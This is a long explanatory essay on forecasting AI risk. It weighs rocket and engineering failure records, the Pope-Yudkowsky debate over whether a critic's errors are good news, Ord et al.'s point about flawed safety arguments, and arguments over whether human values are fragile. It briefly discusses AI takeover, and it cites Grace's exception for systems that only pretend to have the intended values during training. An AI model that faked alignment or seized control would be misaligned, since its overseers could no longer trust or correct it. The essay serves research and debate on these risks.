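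Fallout reached Rongelap and other inhabited atolls, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate Rongelap. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The unexpected yield and unfavourable winds both contributed to the contamination. A 6-megaton explosion in the same winds would probably have contaminated some of the islands too, though less severely.

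In terms of power, Castle Bravo is close to the lucky error in Yudkowsky's rocket analogy, since the bomb released two and a half times the expected energy from the same fuel. Later that month the Americans tested Romeo, a bomb that used ordinary lithium, not enriched with lithium-6. It produced 11 megatons, compared with an original prediction of about 4. This benefited the weapons programme by showing that the expensive enrichment was not essential.

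The same reaction was a disaster when judged by whether the test went as intended, because the safety plans assumed a much smaller explosion. The error asymmetry is therefore incomplete without a definition of harm. For a value specification, the relevant measure is whether the system does what people want, and a system that is more powerful than expected is not necessarily better by that measure.

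### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that unforeseen difficulties often help projects. In *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967), he argued that planners underestimate both the problems they will face and their ability to solve them. The two mistakes roughly cancel out, so people start worthwhile projects that they would have rejected if they had known the difficulties.

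Hirschman's best-known example is a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh. The mill depended on nearby bamboo forests, but soon after it opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as bamboo does once every several decades. The managers found bamboo elsewhere in the country and began research into replacement plants. He believed the mill ended up with a more varied and secure supply than its planners had designed.

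Hirschman drew on 11 projects financed by the World Bank. In 2016 Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, tested the idea on 2,062 projects, including dams, railways, roads, bridges and power plants. On average, costs were 39% higher than planners had estimated and benefits were 10% lower. A project with both average errors would deliver about 35% less benefit per dollar than planned. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded that Hirschman's pattern fits only about 22% of projects, and that in the rest planners overlook both high costs and low benefits.

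Several researchers objected in the journal that had published Flyvbjerg's test. Lavagnon Ika called the test a straw man because it reduced Hirschman's idea to comparing forecast costs and benefits with actual ones. This leaves out the unplanned benefits that Hirschman cared about most. Ika also examined 161 World Bank projects and found more support for Hirschman. Philipp Lepenies argued that Hirschman used the hiding hand to draw attention to possibilities that planners tend to miss, and never meant it as a statistical law. On this reading, an average can't refute him. Flyvbjerg replied that Hirschman had presented the hiding hand as a general principle, which makes it fair to test.

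Flyvbjerg seems right that a general principle needs more than 11 cases behind it, but Ika's point about measurement matters too, because a study that compares results only with the planned benefits is bound to miss some favourable surprises. The cost figures are also imperfect evidence for the error asymmetry. Flyvbjerg himself argues that promoters often give low estimates on purpose to get a project approved, so some of the 39% reflects things people knew and chose not to mention.

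Even if the averages are accurate, the harm they measure is mostly modest. A railway that goes 39% over budget still carries passengers. Hirschman's mechanism also takes time. The managers at Karnaphuli could look for new supplies because the mill survived when the bamboo died, but the engineers of Ariane 5 had less than three seconds between the first fault and the break-up.

### Opportunity and other favourable surprises

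NASA's rover Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004 with a planned mission of 90 Martian days, each about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. It sent its last signal in June 2018, after more than 5,000 Martian days. It had driven about 45 kilometres, while the mission plan called for roughly one.

A design margin explains much of this. The 90 days were a minimum the engineers had to be confident of reaching, not their best guess of how long the rover would last. Suppose they want the rover to have a 95% chance of surviving 90 days, and fatal faults are equally likely on any day. The rover then needs an average life of about 1,750 days, nearly 20 times the plan, and about one such rover in 18 would last as long as Opportunity. For a 99% chance, the average life has to be almost 9,000 days, and more than half of such rovers would last as long as Opportunity. Real parts wear out, so this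 calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows that a cautious plan makes a long life fairly unsurprising.

The margin explains only part of the rover's survival. Engineers expected dust to build up on the solar panels until the rover ran short of power, but gusts of wind repeatedly blew the dust off. This favourable surprise removed a limit that the designers had planned around. The rover needed both the margin and the wind, since clean panels would have been no use if its motors had failed on day 100.

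The wind cleared less dust from the solar panels of InSight, a NASA lander that reached Mars in 2018. The buildup ended the mission in December 2022, but by then InSight had worked for about twice as long as planned. Easterbrook notes that the Mars Pathfinder lander and its small rover also outlived their design lives in 1997.

Some apparent surprises are only good luck within the range that planners allowed for. In December 2021 an Ariane 5 launched the James Webb Space Telescope so accurately that the telescope needed much less fuel to correct its course, and it can now operate for far longer than its required lifetime. As with the rovers, the planners had prepared for something worse, in this case by setting aside fuel for a less accurate launch. Projects with generous margins should produce many more good outcomes of this kind than projects without margins.

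### Cases missing from the record

Statistics on first flights leave out designs that prove unworkable before launch, which makes new projects look more successful than they are. Of the 216 small rockets Kulu lists as of August 2025, 71 are cancelled, and only about 16% have ever attempted to reach orbit. Many of the others are still in development, and companies cancel rockets for lack of money as well as for technical reasons.

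The record is distorted in the other direction because people investigate failures much more thoroughly than successes. After Ariane 5 broke up, searchers recovered both inertial reference units from about 12 square kilometres of swamp and savanna, and a nine-member board worked for five weeks to explain the loss. The flight data also contained several other anomalies, including unexpected pressure variations in the system that moved the main engine's nozzle. The board found that none had caused the failure and that most were minor and normal for a first flight. Unforeseen factors with little or no effect may therefore be the most common kind, as they are among mutations in dengue virus.

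Successful missions can also contain serious errors. Soon after Mars Pathfinder began collecting weather data, its computer started resetting itself. A low-priority task was blocking an urgent one, and a safety timer restarted the system each time this happened. Testers had seen the resets before launch and attributed them to faulty hardware. The mission still succeeded, so a tally of failed missions would omit it.

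Errors that happen to do no harm are even harder to find. In 2004 NASA's Genesis probe crashed in Utah with its samples of the solar wind because a sensor meant to trigger the parachute was upside down. Nobody on the project had known that a mark on the sensor showed its correct orientation. An earlier probe, Stardust, carried the same type of sensor, which engineers had installed correctly by chance. Their mistake was discovered only because Genesis crashed.

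## Whether the builder or the critic is the one who is wrong

In March 2023, a few weeks after the podcast, Pope objected that the engineering record is mostly a record of builders' mistakes, whereas Yudkowsky is an outside commentator listing reasons why the rocket will fail. Learning that an engineer was wrong about part of a rocket he vouched for lowers the odds of a successful flight, but learning that a commentator who predicted failure was wrong about how rockets work raises them.

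### Two readings of the remark

Yudkowsky was speaking off the cuff, and Pope found two ways to punctuate what he said. Yudkowsky said that he had to be wrong about something that makes the problem easier, added "for those people who don't think alignment's going to be all that hard", and then turned immediately to the rocket. (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.) If the quoted phrase belongs with the rocket, he was warning optimists that their own mistakes will probably hurt them, but if it belongs with the sentence before, he was talking about his own mistakes.

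Pope accepts the warning to optimists, though he dislikes the comparison with rockets. He thinks the evidence suggests the problem is easy, so he agrees that learning of an error should make him expect it to be harder. But he concludes that Yudkowsky was talking about himself, because of how Yudkowsky delivers the line in the recording and how a published transcript presents it. Pope noticed the other reading only after typing out the passage.

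On that reading, Pope thinks Yudkowsky made an "extremely serious mistake". Someone who believes a conclusion because of many specific arguments should, on average, believe it less after finding an error in them. Pope could imagine only one case where believing it more would make sense. Suppose Yudkowsky had started, before looking at any evidence, with a one-in-a-million chance that people survive AI, and the evidence had then raised this to one in 10,000. His arguments would be the source of his small hope, so losing some of them would push him back towards one in a million. Pope sees no sign of this position in anything else Yudkowsky has said about AI.

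Pope's rule seems right, but it needs a qualification. Yudkowsky said he was certainly wrong about something, so merely confirming that shouldn't change his estimate. Learning which belief is wrong should change it, and could raise or lower it. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he described an error of his own that he took as bad news. He had once argued, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, that AI would gain abilities very fast through tricks such as improving its own design. He was later unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system could be and still start to generalize, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. The tricks had turned out to be unnecessary. He acknowledged that this also made a longer pause short of superintelligence more plausible, but doubted that the pause would help. One example can't refute a claim about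 averages, but this one shows that correcting a pessimist's mistake isn't always a reason for optimism.

### The exchange in the comments

In a comment on Pope's post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often argue about AI risk, Vaniver agreed that it would be bizarre for Yudkowsky to mean that being wrong should make him more confident, but thought he meant something else. In Vaniver's reading, Yudkowsky is the engineer in the example, and the question is whether engineers are usually disappointed or delighted when a design doesn't work as planned. Vaniver thought they were usually disappointed, because plans tend to be too optimistic, and added that Yudkowsky would be wrong if engineers were generally accurate or pessimistic. Cross and Vesely found that new rockets fail far more often than their engineers calculate, which supports Vaniver's view that plans tend to be too optimistic.

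Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Pope that the analogy was bad. Anyone who estimates the difficulty of a technical problem in advance has to think of both obstacles and ways around them. Byrnes thought people fairly often spot an obstacle but miss the solution, which makes their forecasts too pessimistic. For example, a forecaster might realize that the heat of re-entry will destroy a spaceship without foreseeing that someone will invent better heat-resistant tiles.

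Vaniver replied that Yudkowsky had a different kind of surprise in mind, in which someone solves a technical problem by accident and doesn't notice. For example, it would have been surprising if Thomas Edison had chosen tungsten for his light bulb's filament without thinking hard about filaments. In fact, the change to tungsten took decades.

Both points seem correct, but they concern different people. A forecaster can be too pessimistic, as with the tiles. The filament example shows why a builder who hasn't recognized a problem is unlikely to solve it. The argument from unknown failure modes relies on the filament example, because nobody can set out to invent tiles against heat they don't know about. Byrnes accepted Vaniver's point about accidents but said it left the other half of the analogy without a meaning. Yudkowsky had been discussing the forecaster's question of how hard the AI problem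 is and whether anyone will solve it.

Vaniver then conceded that Yudkowsky had left out a step, and tried to supply it. It is common for a problem to be harder than people think, which would be the case here if Yudkowsky is right and the optimists are wrong. If the optimists are right instead, the problem is easier than people think, which is uncommon. But Vaniver saw that "people" in the second case means Yudkowsky, and outside observers like him overestimate difficulty fairly often.

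Vaniver also wished that Yudkowsky had discussed the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses for comparison. The relevant expertise could be in making AI systems capable or in making them do what people want. AI developers have an excellent record on capability, where many experienced sceptics have been wrong, but a shorter and more mixed record on controlling what a system aims at. A forecaster who looks at capability will therefore expect the critics to be wrong again, while one who looks at control has less reason to.

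The commenter Noosphere89 thought that AI researchers had already found their heat-resistant tiles in pretraining from human feedback, which brings human preferences into training from the start rather than adding them at the end. Byrnes disagreed but considered the matter off topic. Noosphere89 later withdrew most of another comment praising the same method and reported becoming somewhat more pessimistic.

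### The fallback rate

The disagreement is easier to see in numbers. Suppose "critic right" means that the critic's case for failure is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given that". Then

P(failure) = P(failure | critic right) × P(critic right) + P(failure | critic wrong) × P(critic wrong)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the critic's case is sound, and a 99% chance of failure if it is. The overall chance of failure then depends on the fallback rate, which is the chance of failure if the case is unsound. With a fallback rate of 0.5, the overall chance is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.89. With a fallback rate of 0.9, it is about 0.97. The table adds a much lower fallback rate and two lower probabilities that the critic's case is sound.

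| Fallback rate | Critic 80% likely to be right | Critic 50% likely to be right | Critic 20% likely to be right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Pope is right that less trust in the critic always lowers the chance of failure here. It would raise that chance only if the fallback rate were above 0.99, as in his one-in-a-million case. But the size of the change depends heavily on the fallback rate. When trust in the critic falls from 80% to 20%, the chance of failure drops by only about 5 percentage points if the fallback rate is 0.9, but by 56 points if it is 0.05, which is roughly Pope's own estimate of the chance of doom. The dispute is therefore mainly about the fallback rate, since someone who thinks it is high can accept nearly all of Pope's argument and still be very worried.

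These inputs are only illustrations, and it is fair to ask whether anyone could find real ones. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 after engineers warned against the launch. As with AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to use rough numbers, but it doesn't help to decide whether an input should be 0.5 or 0.9.

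Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, says some people seem to start with a probability of AI catastrophe near 50%. They ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, as though evidence were needed to lower that probability. Others, including Garfinkel, start with a low probability and want arguments for raising it. He thinks it is unclear how anyone should choose a starting point, and that evidence and arguments can move people only so far on a risk this hard to analyse. He is therefore not surprised that estimates vary so much.

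The record of rocket launches is one possible starting point. First flights failed 73% of the time for newcomers and 33% of the time for established companies. If the critic is 80% likely to be right, using these figures as the fallback rate gives a 94% or 86% chance of failure, respectively. But this assumes that AI resembles rocketry, which Pope denies, partly because he thinks neural networks tolerate changes that would destroy a rocket.

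Byrnes shows that a person can reject the analogy and still have a high fallback rate. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up of responses to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he agreed with about 90% of the book and disputed some of its reasoning, but emphasized that its conclusions were overdetermined, meaning that they have enough separate reasons behind them to hold even if a few of those reasons fail.

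How much a critic's error matters depends on how the critic's reasons fit together. If any one of five problems would ruin the project, a critic who is wrong about two of them may still be right that it will fail. But if failure requires all five, a single error is enough to defeat the critic's argument. The argument from unknown failure modes needs all of its premises to be true, but within each premise there may be many separate ways to fail. Refuting one predicted mechanism should therefore lower the estimated chance of failure much less than refuting the one-try condition would.

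People also disagree about how likely the critic is to be right. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel disputes that Yudkowsky has an exceptionally good record of thinking about AI. Pope gives the example of generative adversarial networks, a method for teaching AI to produce images. Yudkowsky had assumed that the method was too delicate to have worked on the first try. Its inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said it did, after less than a day's work. Vaniver counted this against Yudkowsky but had heard that many people had tried similar ideas and failed before Goodfellow succeeded. If so, the method was hard and Goodfellow was unusually good at it.

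### Flaws in arguments for safety

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to the opposite case, in which experts say that a disaster is almost impossible. The probability an expert calculates is conditional on the calculation being sound.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so we allow only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and only a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The overall risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

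A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may even be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. They also examined a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator. The analysis used about 30 steps to calculate that the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is far larger than the calculated risk.

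The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. A flaw in a safety argument is a reason for doubt, but the activity may still be safe.

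This problem affects more extreme estimates even more. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would cause a black-hole disaster. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster given a flaw, the combined probability would be 10⁻¹⁸. That is still negligible for most purposes, but it is 10²² times as large as Mangano's figure.

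### The atmospheric ignition calculation

The Manhattan Project's worry about igniting the atmosphere is a good case to apply this method to, although Ord and colleagues don't discuss it. The physicists feared that fusing nitrogen would release enough heat to make more nitrogen fuse, and so on around the world. They compared the energy the reaction would produce with the energy the hot gas would lose, mainly as radiation. The losses were larger, so the reaction should die out. In a 1946 report, the year after the first test, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

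An argument like this doesn't produce a probability. If the physics is right, the atmosphere can't ignite, so the only risk is that the physics is wrong. Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculation gave slightly less. It is hard to see how an energy comparison could have given such a figure.

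Compton's limit is also very strict if the argument itself might be wrong. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, combined with a 1% chance of ignition if the flaw exists, gives a risk of ten in a million, more than three times his limit. With the same chance of a flaw, the physicists would have met the limit only if they had reason to think that ignition was less than 0.3% likely even if they had made a serious mistake.

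Nuclear physicists did make such mistakes. Eight years after the 1946 report, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb overlooked the lithium-7 reaction, which Ord and colleagues cite as an example of a model failing in a serious, high-stakes experiment. The best protection they suggest is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. In case that was wrong, they also argued that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

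### Applying the same doubt to predictions of failure

Ord and colleagues state that their reasoning is symmetric. If an argument implies that a disaster is very likely, doubt about the argument should lower that probability. A person who distrusts a physicist's estimate of one in a billion should, for the same reason, distrust a critic's estimate of 99%.

One commenter on Pope's post objected that discovering an error only makes people more uncertain and need not change their best estimate. Ord and colleagues considered a similar objection and agreed that it works in general. The objection fails for extreme estimates because nearly all the alternatives are on one side. An estimate of 99% can rise by only one percentage point but can fall by 99.

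The possibility of hidden errors matters much less when estimates are less extreme. In the collider cases, a small doubt can multiply the risk by a thousand or more, but it hardly changes a risk that is already 10%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". So people who fear AI don't need to cite hidden flaws in safety arguments to show that the risk deserves attention, and optimists can't dismiss the risk merely by noting that pessimists make mistakes.

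Doubt about the critic has a larger relative effect on the chance of success than on the chance of failure. If the critic has an 80% chance of being right and the fallback rate is 0.5, the chance of failure falls from 99% to 89%, while the chance of success rises from 1% to almost 11%.

### Hoping for a favourable surprise

About 93% of that chance of success comes from cases in which the critic is wrong. With a fallback rate of 0.9, the share is still about 71%. This is why Yudkowsky can expect failure and still put his hope in a favourable surprise, or "positive model violation".

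The hope is consistent with the rocket remark if the remark means that few of the possible flaws would be favourable, or, in the formula's terms, that the fallback rate is high. Pope's accusation of a serious mistake then seems too strong, since Yudkowsky can accept that finding errors in his case would be good news on average. But Pope is still right that the analogy gives little support for a high fallback rate, because it describes how builders' mistakes affect rockets, while the fallback rate depends on how hard AI would turn out to be if Yudkowsky were mistaken.

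Yudkowsky also calls such a surprise a "miracle", which makes it sound rarer than it has to be. Winning a lottery without buying a ticket would contradict a very reliable model of how lotteries work. No model of future AI is nearly as reliable, so even a good one will probably be wrong in places, sometimes in people's favour.

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a participant asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign researchers if he were in charge. He said he didn't know, and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. But he said people could prepare for a favourable surprise without knowing what it would be, mainly by doing sensible things that would help them use it. For example, he wanted to be able to run large AI projects with trustworthy people who wouldn't publish their results, which he thought would plausibly be necessary in any world where such a surprise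 occurred.

He didn't expect the surprise to solve the problem at once. Turning it into a safe system would take some minimum time, and he feared that competitors would use published research to build a dangerous system first. He therefore wanted companies such as DeepMind to let researchers keep their findings secret without losing pay or promotion, and to start doing so well before their systems were obviously close to AGI. Otherwise, a discovery that made the problem easier might come too late to use.

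## Whether human flourishing is a narrow target

If only a few of the futures that AI could bring about are good, a critic can be wrong about many failure mechanisms and still be right to expect failure. Yudkowsky thinks good futures are few because human values are both complex and fragile, though neither claim implies the other.

Complex values need not be fragile. If a person cares equally about a thousand things, and the worth of a future is the sum of how well it does on each, leaving one out entirely loses only 0.1% of the possible value. Someone who cares only about conscious pleasure has simple values, but they are fragile, because a future full of machines that smile and laugh without feeling anything would be worthless to that person.

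Complexity alone may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. The human genome has about three billion letters and fits in less than a gigabyte, so whatever our genes contribute to human values can be described in that much space. Culture and experience add more, but the largest language models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and developers train them on much of what people have written about both. Fragility is the more worrying claim, because it implies that even a long and nearly complete description could fail.

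### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it come, reliably and in detail, from human morals and the standards people use to revise them. He would welcome a galaxy of unfamiliar beings with pleasures he can't imagine, but he thinks the future will be dull if its goals lose that connection to human values.

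Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values except the desire not to do the same thing over and over might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether the discoveries and relationships are real, and so spend eternity in an illusion. A third might value real discoveries but not conscious experience, and so make discoveries that no one is conscious to enjoy. Yudkowsky isn't sure that the third is possible. He claims that more than one such omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

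Yudkowsky expects most goal-seeking systems to explore until they are fairly sure which option is best, and then to spend nearly all their time repeating it. Suppose someone moves to a town with 50 restaurants and wants only to eat as well as possible. She tries many of them in the first few months, and once she is fairly sure which is best, she eats there every night. People want novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky considers an accident of evolution. So even if any intelligent system needs something like boredom, because a system that only repeats itself can't learn, he thinks this need would give it the wrong kind of boredom. Some readers objected that competition keeps changing the environment, so exploring never stops being useful. That may be true, but only while there are competitors.

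The essay states its conclusion more than it defends it, and Yudkowsky says a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts. In each of his examples, a mind that lacks a whole component of value controls the entire future. His critics have attacked both features of these examples.

### Slightly different values under intense optimization

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith stated the claim that value is fragile more precisely. In his version, if two agents' values differ slightly even after each has thought them through, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, be worth little by the other's.

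Similar values tend to produce similar behaviour when pursued mildly but can lead to very different results when pursued intensely. For example, some utilitarians want the highest average happiness and others want the highest total. Today both would support a cure for malaria. If they could redesign a galaxy, the first group might create a few blissful people and the second an enormous number of people who are much less happy. Carlsmith therefore thinks fragility probably requires some extreme optimization, though he considers how much an open question. He also warns against relying on the standard example of an AI that wants only paperclips. Even a mild effort to make paperclips produces little that people value, but wanting only paperclips is far more than a slight departure from human values.

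The definition also depends on whether people who disagree now would come to agree if they had enough time and information to reflect. If they would, many different starting points could lead to the same values, even if those values were a narrow target. If they wouldn't, and value is fragile, each of us should expect to be disappointed by almost anyone else's ideal future, and fragility would be a problem between people as well as between people and machines.

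It is also unclear whether future systems would optimize this intensely. A paperclip maximizer has only one goal, always benefits from more resources, and cares about the distant future without limit. An AI that got 99% of what it wanted from a small share of the available resources would have much less to gain from taking the rest. Dividing power among several AI systems might lead to milder optimization, but Carlsmith hasn't found a convincing argument that it would. Three systems that wanted paperclips, staples and drawing pins respectively could share the universe without producing anything people value.

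Fragility mainly affects how bad an AI takeover would be, more than how likely it is, since even an AI with excellent values might take control if it were easy. But fragility applies to the AI's values too. An AI with values slightly different from ours might see little worth in a future that people had optimized, which would give it a stronger reason to prevent that future.

### Shortfalls that multiply

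*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues that human flourishing is a narrow target even if people avoid obvious catastrophes and become very rich. On the essay's scale, extinction is worth 0, the best feasible future is worth 1, and a "mostly great" future is worth at least 0.5. The scale is defined by gambles, so a future is worth less than 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better.

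They suggest that the value of a future may be roughly the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. The table compares the product of ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, with their average.

| Scores on the ten factors | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| All 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
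| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The last row matches Yudkowsky's examples, in which one missing value ruins everything. The third row is in some ways more troubling because nothing in it has gone badly wrong.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a version with five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is about 0.03, and about one such future in 1,300 has a product above 0.5.

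The essay illustrates where the shortfalls might come from by describing a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live freely on a healthy Earth or beyond it. Its inhabitants might own digital minds that deserve better treatment, have a population that is far too small or too large, or be wrong about what makes a life go well. They could be content and never notice the flaw. The essay points out that many moral traditions already see a catastrophe in today's world, though they disagree about whether it is abortion, factory farming, the destruction of nature or something else.

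As with the parts of a series system, the five-factor result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also handle the other questions well. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, the chance of a product above 0.5 rises from one in 1,300 to about 13%. The assumption that value multiplies is also debatable. The essay compares a flawed future to a life that is going well except for severe depression, which can spoil everything else. But people can often make up for having less of one good thing with more of another, as when someone with few friends finds satisfaction in work.

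On this scale, a future worth 0.11 has missed most of what was possible, but it could still be wonderful by any ordinary standard. The essay acknowledges that its view has a counterintuitive result: a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than many futures that seem wonderful.

### Ethical views that make the target wide

Someone could hold that people who are rich, free and happy already have most of what matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views like this "easygoing", and found it surprisingly hard to turn one into a consistent theory.

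They start with views on which value grows in proportion to resources, such as the view that we should maximize total wellbeing. On these views, a civilization confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Using all of them would not be enough either. The essay says the best uses of matter and energy are likely to be far better than typical ones, so most resources would have to go to something close to the best use.

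An upper limit on value makes the target wide only if the limit is fairly low and applies to the difference humanity makes. A civilization could then come close to the limit without using all available resources. If the limit instead applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilizations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is still roughly proportional to the resources humanity uses.

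The result then depends on how the theory combines good and bad. Suppose one happy star system is enough to reach half the maximum value of 1, and one miserable star system is equally bad. If a theory scores good and bad separately, a civilization of 10²² happy star systems gets almost 1 for the good, but a single miserable one lowers its total by half a point. The target is still narrow, because almost any misery is too much. If the theory instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, one miserable star system makes no noticeable difference, and the target is wide.

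The essay finds this last theory implausible because it implies that a million galaxies of misery, exactly offset by happiness elsewhere, would be no better than extinction, but that adding one pleasant star system would make the future mostly great. The views that make the target narrow also have strange implications. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A reader who is more confident that this is wrong than in any general theory of value could reasonably keep the easygoing view. The argument also leaves out ethical views that can't rank every pair of futures.

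### Whether machines can learn values as they learn faces

Yudkowsky's examples each leave something out of a list of values. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that trained systems make this kind of mistake (*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, 2022). She points out that human faces could be called fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A system that learns from many examples tends instead to get everything slightly wrong, and we can learn little about errors of that kind from cases where a whole component is missing.

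Grace also argues that human values are a region rather than a single point. People would probably still differ somewhat after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell inside this region would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving it to some other person. The question is therefore whether developers can get close enough, not whether they can align an AI perfectly, and nobody knows how close is enough. Grace makes one important exception for systems that only pretend to have the intended values during training, because their real values could be almost anything.

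Nate Soares replied that he would be impressed when the most face-like image possible, according to an AI, looked human. Generative adversarial networks, which made Grace's example faces, illustrate his point. They train two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to judge whether images are real. The first produces convincing faces, but searching for the image that scores highest with a network that judges images often yields a pattern of noise. Grace's defenders responded that nobody makes faces that way, and that the network that produces images gives ordinary faces even when set to its most typical output.

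Both sides seem right about faces. Which comparison suits a future AI depends on how it chooses its actions. If it acts as a decent person typically would, it is like the network that produces faces. If it searches possible plans for the one with the highest score, it is like the search for the most face-like image, and even a good model of human values may not be accurate enough to guide that search.

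### What counts as a small error

Fragility means that small errors cause large losses, so judging whether values are fragile requires a way to measure the size of an error. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that no such measure is given in advance. Changing one digit on a cheque barely changes the ink but can greatly change the payment. Similarly, two ideas that seem nearly identical to people may be far apart in an AI's internal representation, and the reverse is also possible. Wentworth thinks human values are definitely fragile by many mathematically simple measures of distance, though perhaps not by the measure people use intuitively.

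Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought this left out how the system acts. He described fragility as how much the outcome changes, by human standards, when someone slightly changes the motives of whoever is in charge. The same flaw in a set of values might be disastrous in a system that searches for the best possible score and harmless in one that settles for a good score. It also matters whether the surrounding society can notice the problem and respond. Two people who agree about human values can therefore disagree about whether value is fragile, if one imagines a single all-powerful AI and the other imagines many limited ones.

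Wentworth preferred to keep the two questions apart, so that an answer about human values could be reused for many different scenarios. In the discussion that followed, they found a formulation that both thought useful. Near the best possible world, value drops steeply in some directions and gently in others. Suppose the worth of a world is

100 − 50a² − 0.5b²

where a and b are two ways in which it can differ from the best one. An error of 1 in a costs 50 points, while an error of the same size in b costs half a point. If circumstances keep the AI's errors to directions like b, value isn't fragile in practice. As in Fisher's model, the size of an error means little without knowing what the design can tolerate.

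Turner also cited a result showing that whether value is fragile depends on how we measure the distance between an AI's values and the true ones. If the distance is the AI's largest error in valuing any possible future, value is provably not fragile. Suppose that error is at most 5 points and the best future is truly worth 90. The AI scores that future at 85 or more, so whatever future it chooses must also score at least 85 and be truly worth at least 80. The loss can't exceed 10 points, however hard the AI searches.

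It is difficult to make the estimate close for every possible future. Training checks a system's estimates only on the training examples, and a powerful search may lead far away from them. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah nevertheless expected machine learning to do well, because it has repeatedly learned good measures of similarity that nobody could write down, for instance in recognizing speech and images. Wentworth replied that people wouldn't be able to tell whether a system had learned the human measure or merely a useful one. He compared relying on such a system to building the world's largest bridge based on experience with past bridges, without running a simulation. The two positions are compatible, because Shah was predicting what will probably happen and Wentworth wanted a guarantee.

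### Knowing values and acting on them

Language models offer some direct evidence about whether human values are hard to specify. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. If so, developers could ask such a model how good an outcome is and use its answers as a rough specification of human values. He thought that MIRI's researchers had expected such a specification to be much harder to get, and that they should therefore become more optimistic.

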